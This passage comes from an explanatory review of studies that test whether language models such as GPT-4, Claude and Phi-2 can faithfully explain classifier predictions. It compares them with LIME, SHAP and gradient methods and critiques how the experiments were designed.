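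Dhaini and colleagues examined faithfulness more closely with two automatic tests of the models' own explanations. In the simpler test, the model edits its explanation to support a different answer, then answers the question again, given the edited version. The explanation counts as faithful if the model's answer changes to match. The other test combines a similar check with two more: whether the explanation contains enough information to answer questions about it, and whether the model detects when the explanation's most important words are missing.

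Compared with choosing explanations at random, choosing the most faithful ones raised accuracy by about 1 point on average under either test of faithfulness. Choosing the least faithful lowered it by about 4 points, but under the simpler test this drop was entirely due to the math problems of GSM8K, where accuracy fell by 38 points. On the other five benchmarks, the least faithful explanations under the simpler test gave an average accuracy of 73.7%, compared with 72.0% for the most faithful and 70.9% for a random choice.

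These results don't prove that faithfulness is irrelevant, because the tests may not measure it well. The two tests gave different results for half of the explanations, as often as either would differ from a coin toss. The simpler test also gives a model credit for following whatever explanation it sees, even if it didn't rely on the original one. Dhaini and colleagues accept that neither test directly reveals the reasoning behind an answer.

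## Can a language model explain another model's predictions?

Kroeger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to explain the predictions of small classifiers, reversing the approach of AMPLIFY, which used a small model's explanations to help a large one. The classifiers used tables of data to make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower would default. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, a linear model whose coefficients are easy to read. They then asked the language models which features had mattered most to each of 100 predictions.

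The 2023 version of the paper tested four prompts. The 2024 revision cut them to three and added a larger neural network and classifiers of written reviews.

### The three prompts

Perturb ICL (for in-context learning) shows the language model what happens when one person's record changes slightly. The Blood dataset, for example, covers 748 blood donors in Taiwan, and the classifier predicts whether each will donate again. The prompt calls the four features A, B, C and D and lists 16 perturbations of one donor's record. These are four of them:

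| Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | Change in D | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.260 | −0.037 | −0.287 | 0.040 | 0 |
| −0.302 | −0.051 | 0.232 | 0.156 | 1 |
| 0.311 | −0.081 | −0.111 | −0.072 | 0 |
| −0.326 | 0.092 | 0.125 | 0.082 | 1 |

The prompt then includes an instruction to list the most important features in order. GPT-4 found that the output tended to change when A fell and C rose, found no clear pattern for B or D, and answered A, C, B, D, which was correct. For another donor with the same true order, it incorrectly answered A, B, C, D.

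Perturb+Guide ICL adds instructions for analysing the rows. For each feature in turn, the model compares the rows where the feature rose with those where it fell, rates the feature's importance from 0 to 100, and inserts it into a running ranking.

The Explain ICL prompt gives the language model the records of four people instead of perturbations. Each record comes with the classifier's prediction and a ranking of the features from an existing method such as LIME. The prompt ends with a new person's record and prediction, and the language model has to rank the features for that person.

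### Results for logistic regression

A logistic regression's coefficients give researchers a reference ranking of features for checking explanations. This time, the researchers compared each explanation with the coefficients instead of with another explanation, using feature agreement and the stricter rank agreement. The table gives feature agreement, combining the results for the top one, two and three features. "GPT-4" means GPT-4 with the Perturb+Guide prompt.

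| | Blood (4 features) | Recidivism (6) | Credit (10) | Adult (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| GPT-4 | 0.875 | 0.756 | 0.646 | 0.669 |
| SHAP | 0.723 | 0.473 | 0.212 | 0.387 |
| Random ranking | 0.502 | 0.308 | 0.173 | 0.130 |

GPT-4 did much better than a random ranking on every dataset, but clearly worse than gradients or LIME. Blood has only four features, so a random ranking scores about 0.5 on it, which makes GPT-4's 0.875 less impressive. Rank agreement was lower, at 0.742 on Blood and 0.275 on Recidivism.

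LIME limited to 16 samples does about as well as GPT-4, according to the 2024 revision. In the 2023 version, GPT-4 did better. But the two do not seem to have used the same samples. LIME draws its own at random, whereas the researchers picked the rows for GPT-4's prompt from 10,000 perturbations they generated for each person.

Kroeger and colleagues describe two ways of picking the rows, either at random or by taking those on which the classifier was most confident. The Blood prompt quoted above looks like the second kind. The noise was the same for every feature, yet across the 16 rows A moved by 0.29 on average, C by 0.17, B by 0.10 and D by 0.08. Sorting the features by how far they moved gives the correct order without looking at the outputs, both here and for the donor that GPT-4 got wrong. This happens because a classifier tends to be most confident when its important features have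 moved furthest. If the main experiments used rows like these, GPT-4 had an easier task than LIME did with 16 random samples.

According to the abstract of the 2023 version, language models identified the most important feature with 72.19% accuracy, averaged over "four datasets and two ML models". The results behind this figure cover only logistic regression, because feature agreement requires known coefficients. The 2024 abstract no longer includes the figure.

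Scores also varied widely around the average. In the 2024 results, GPT-4 with Perturb ICL named the top feature correctly every time on Credit and 98.8% of the time on Blood, but 71.6% of the time on Adult and 1.1% on Recidivism. A random choice scored 13% on Recidivism, and Perturb+Guide ICL raised GPT-4's score there to 26.9%. The researchers explain the 1.1% score by noting that the two largest coefficients are almost equal. GPT-4 usually put both features in its top two, but in alphabetical order, which was the wrong order. Because the coefficients are so close, the mistake matters little to the accuracy of the explanation, but it means that the "main reason" for a prediction about a defendant depended on which letter the researchers had assigned to which column.

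### Does GPT-4 match existing methods?

Both versions of the paper conclude that language models can explain predictions about as well as established methods. Some of the evidence from logistic regression follows from the mathematics of that model, regardless of the language model's ability.

Write $w_j$ for the coefficient of feature $j$ and $p$ for the predicted probability. The gradient of a logistic regression is

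$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j} = p(1-p)\,w_j$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ varies between people but not between features, so ranking the features by the size of the gradient always gives the same order as ranking them by the size of the coefficients. When the four examples in Explain ICL come from a gradient method, they all show this ranking. It is also the right answer for the new person, so GPT-4 can match the gradient method by copying the ranking from the examples.

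The results look like copying. When GPT-4 saw gradient rankings, its feature agreement was 0.997 on Blood and Recidivism, 0.984 on Credit and 0.938 on Adult. On Credit and Adult the standard error rounds to zero, so the score hardly varied between people, as one would expect if GPT-4 gave nearly everyone the same, slightly wrong ranking. (These scores are not comparable with those in the table above, because they also count longer lists, up to the full set of features, where agreement is automatic.)

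GPT-4's lead over SHAP and Gradient × Input has a different explanation. Both methods take account of a person's feature values as well as the coefficients. For a logistic regression, Gradient × Input ranks features by the size of $w_j x_j$. SHAP, if applied to the log-odds and with independent features, ranks them by the size of

$$w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average. As with the model that computed $2a + 0.1b$, a feature with a small coefficient can still contribute most to one prediction, here if its value is far enough from average. SHAP correctly ranks such a feature first, but the coefficients do not, so feature agreement counts SHAP's answer as an error.

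SHAP's score of 0.212 on Credit, barely above random, therefore doesn't show that it explained the model badly, since SHAP values measure something other than the coefficients. GPT-4's higher score doesn't make it a better explainer than SHAP either. It shows only that GPT-4's answers are closer to the coefficients.

Kroeger and colleagues also noticed in 2023 that GPT-4, when given SHAP or Gradient × Input rankings, sometimes agreed with the coefficients more than those methods did. They took this as a hint that language models can use internal knowledge to improve an explanation. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 blended the four rankings it was given, which would average out the differences between individuals and leave something closer to the coefficients. The effect was small, and it was reversed on the Blood dataset.

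### Neural networks and written reviews

A neural network has no coefficients to serve as a reference, so the researchers measured prediction gaps. They added a little random noise to the features that an explanation called important, held the others fixed, and recorded the average change in the prediction:

$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\,\lvert f(x) - f(x') \rvert\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is the noisy copy. A good explanation should give a large gap. A second measure, PGU, adds noise to the features the explanation left out, and a small gap is better. The table shows PGI for the smaller of the two networks, again with the Perturb+Guide prompt.

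| | Blood | Recidivism | Credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.115 | 0.149 | 0.173 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4 | 0.104 | 0.146 | 0.165 | 0.208 |
| SHAP | 0.098 | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.075 |
| Random ranking | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.053 | 0.064 |

GPT-4 came close to the gradient method without access to the network's internals. This is better evidence than the logistic regression results, because a network's gradients can rank the features differently for different people. The comparison with SHAP is still unfair, since adding small, equal amounts of noise measures sensitivity, as gradients do.

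The rankings for these networks also probably varied little. Explain ICL nearly matched the gradient method here as well, with a PGI of 0.230 against 0.234 on Adult. Its prompt doesn't describe how the network behaves near the new person's record, and GPT-4 could hardly have worked that out from four other people. More likely, the same few features mattered for almost everyone. The networks' accuracy suggests that they had learned something close to a linear rule. It equalled the logistic regression's accuracy on Recidivism, beat it by less than three percentage points on Credit and Adult, and was lower on Blood. One fixed ranking for everybody might have scored as well as GPT-4, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

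The experiments on written reviews avoid this problem because each review contains different words. The researchers trained small classifiers to label reviews from Amazon, IMDb and Yelp as positive or negative. They showed GPT-4 which words they had removed from a review and whether the label changed, then asked for the three most important words. If GPT-4 chose correctly, removing those words should change the classifier's prediction a lot.

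| Prediction gap | Amazon | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.429 | 0.486 | 0.382 |
| LIME, 16 samples | 0.396 | 0.359 | 0.380 |
| GPT-4, Perturb ICL | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.300 |
| Random words | 0.304 | 0.291 | 0.271 |

The standard errors are 0.03 to 0.04, so GPT-4's lead over random words is reasonably convincing only on Amazon. The researchers stress that GPT-4 beat six gradient-based methods, but on IMDb all six did worse than random words. The more serious comparison is with LIME, which scored higher than GPT-4 on all three datasets.

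### Refusals and long prompts

GPT-4 sometimes gave unusable answers. With Perturb ICL, it declined to answer or ignored the required format in 18% of its replies about the logistic regression on Adult, though the average across datasets and models was under 5%. Perturb+Guide ICL eliminated the problem for GPT-4. In one reply about Adult, GPT-4 wrote that any conclusion from the data would be "purely speculative" and then guessed five features, two of which were in the true top five.

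Kroeger and colleagues found that the language models' explanations got worse as the number of examples in the prompt rose to 64, whereas LIME becomes more accurate with more samples. They suggest that the models were bad at finding the relevant information in long prompts. Newer models handle long prompts better, so this limit may no longer apply.

### Newer models and real feature names

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on credit decisions. They used 39,239 loans from the lender LendingClub, each with 24 features, to build a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. They tested the language models' explanations on 500 loans per setting.

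In the easier task, the prompt supplied the correct ranking and asked the language model to repeat it. The three models made one mistake in 3,000 replies, changing "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in a feature's name.

In the harder task, the language model received the borrower's details and the predicted probability of default, and had to name the four most important features. The table shows the share that matched the reference, first with no examples in the prompt and then with two example borrowers and their correct top features. Choosing four of the 24 features at random would score 0.167 on average.

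| | Logistic regression: no examples | Logistic regression: two examples | XGBoost: no examples | XGBoost: two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.204 |

Without examples, two of the three models did worse than chance on the logistic regression. Geng and colleagues conclude that language models should put existing attributions into words rather than replace the methods that produce them.

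These results don't contradict the ones for Perturb ICL, because Geng and colleagues showed the models no perturbed inputs. With no examples, a prompt contained almost no information about how the classifier worked, so the language models could only rely on general ideas about credit risk. The version with two examples is closer to Explain ICL, but the correct ranking varied from one borrower to the next, because the reference was each coefficient multiplied by the borrower's feature value for the logistic regression, and SHAP for XGBoost. Copying an example no longer gave the right answer, and agreement fell far below the near-perfect scores Explain ICL achieved with gradient rankings. The choice of examples may also have lowered agreement, since they were the borrowers with the highest and lowest predicted risk in the training data.

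Geng and colleagues object that the earlier experiments used features without real-world meaning, and so tested how models handle symbols more than how they explain actual decisions. The experiments used real data, but the prompts replaced feature names such as "income" with letters. This makes the experiments less like a bank's use of a language model, but a cleaner test of faithfulness, because a model that receives only letters cannot choose a feature because its name sounds plausible. In the credit study, the models received every feature's name, and the names alone did not lead them to the right answers.

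More favourable evidence is scarce. Geng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mohanty and colleagues on disease prevention, in which language models given a few examples produced attribution patterns similar to those of established methods. As with Explain ICL, this result is stronger evidence if the correct attributions differ between patients.

A language model can make mistakes even when it only has to put correct attributions into prose. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave attributions from SHAP and LIME to Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and asked it to explain why an applicant who earned $92,000 was a high risk for a loan of the same amount. Phi-2 wrote that the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture all increased the risk, but the attributions showed that all three reduced it. Age was not on the list that Phi-2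 had received. Phi-2 got the direction right for only one of the four factors that the researchers could check, and it never mentioned the size of the loan, which was the largest factor. Pratama and Tseng point out that a single case can't establish a failure rate, and Phi-2 is tiny by current standards. But its text was fluent and would probably have passed a casual review.

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, studied explanations that a language model generates for a program's actions in games and planning problems, rather than feature attributions. They tested whether language models could identify facts that a correct explanation would need, such as which action was best or whether a position was a dead end. Software that analyses every possible state supplied the exact answers. Across seven small environments, Qwen3.5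 averaged 85%, Gemma 4 31B 70% and Gemma 3 1B 43%, while random answers averaged 51%. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the famous river-crossing puzzle with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, but only 59% on a scheduling problem where random answers scored 53%, so familiarity may account for some of its success. Even a perfect score would not show that a language model can explain the program's choices, since it can identify the best action without identifying why the program chose it.
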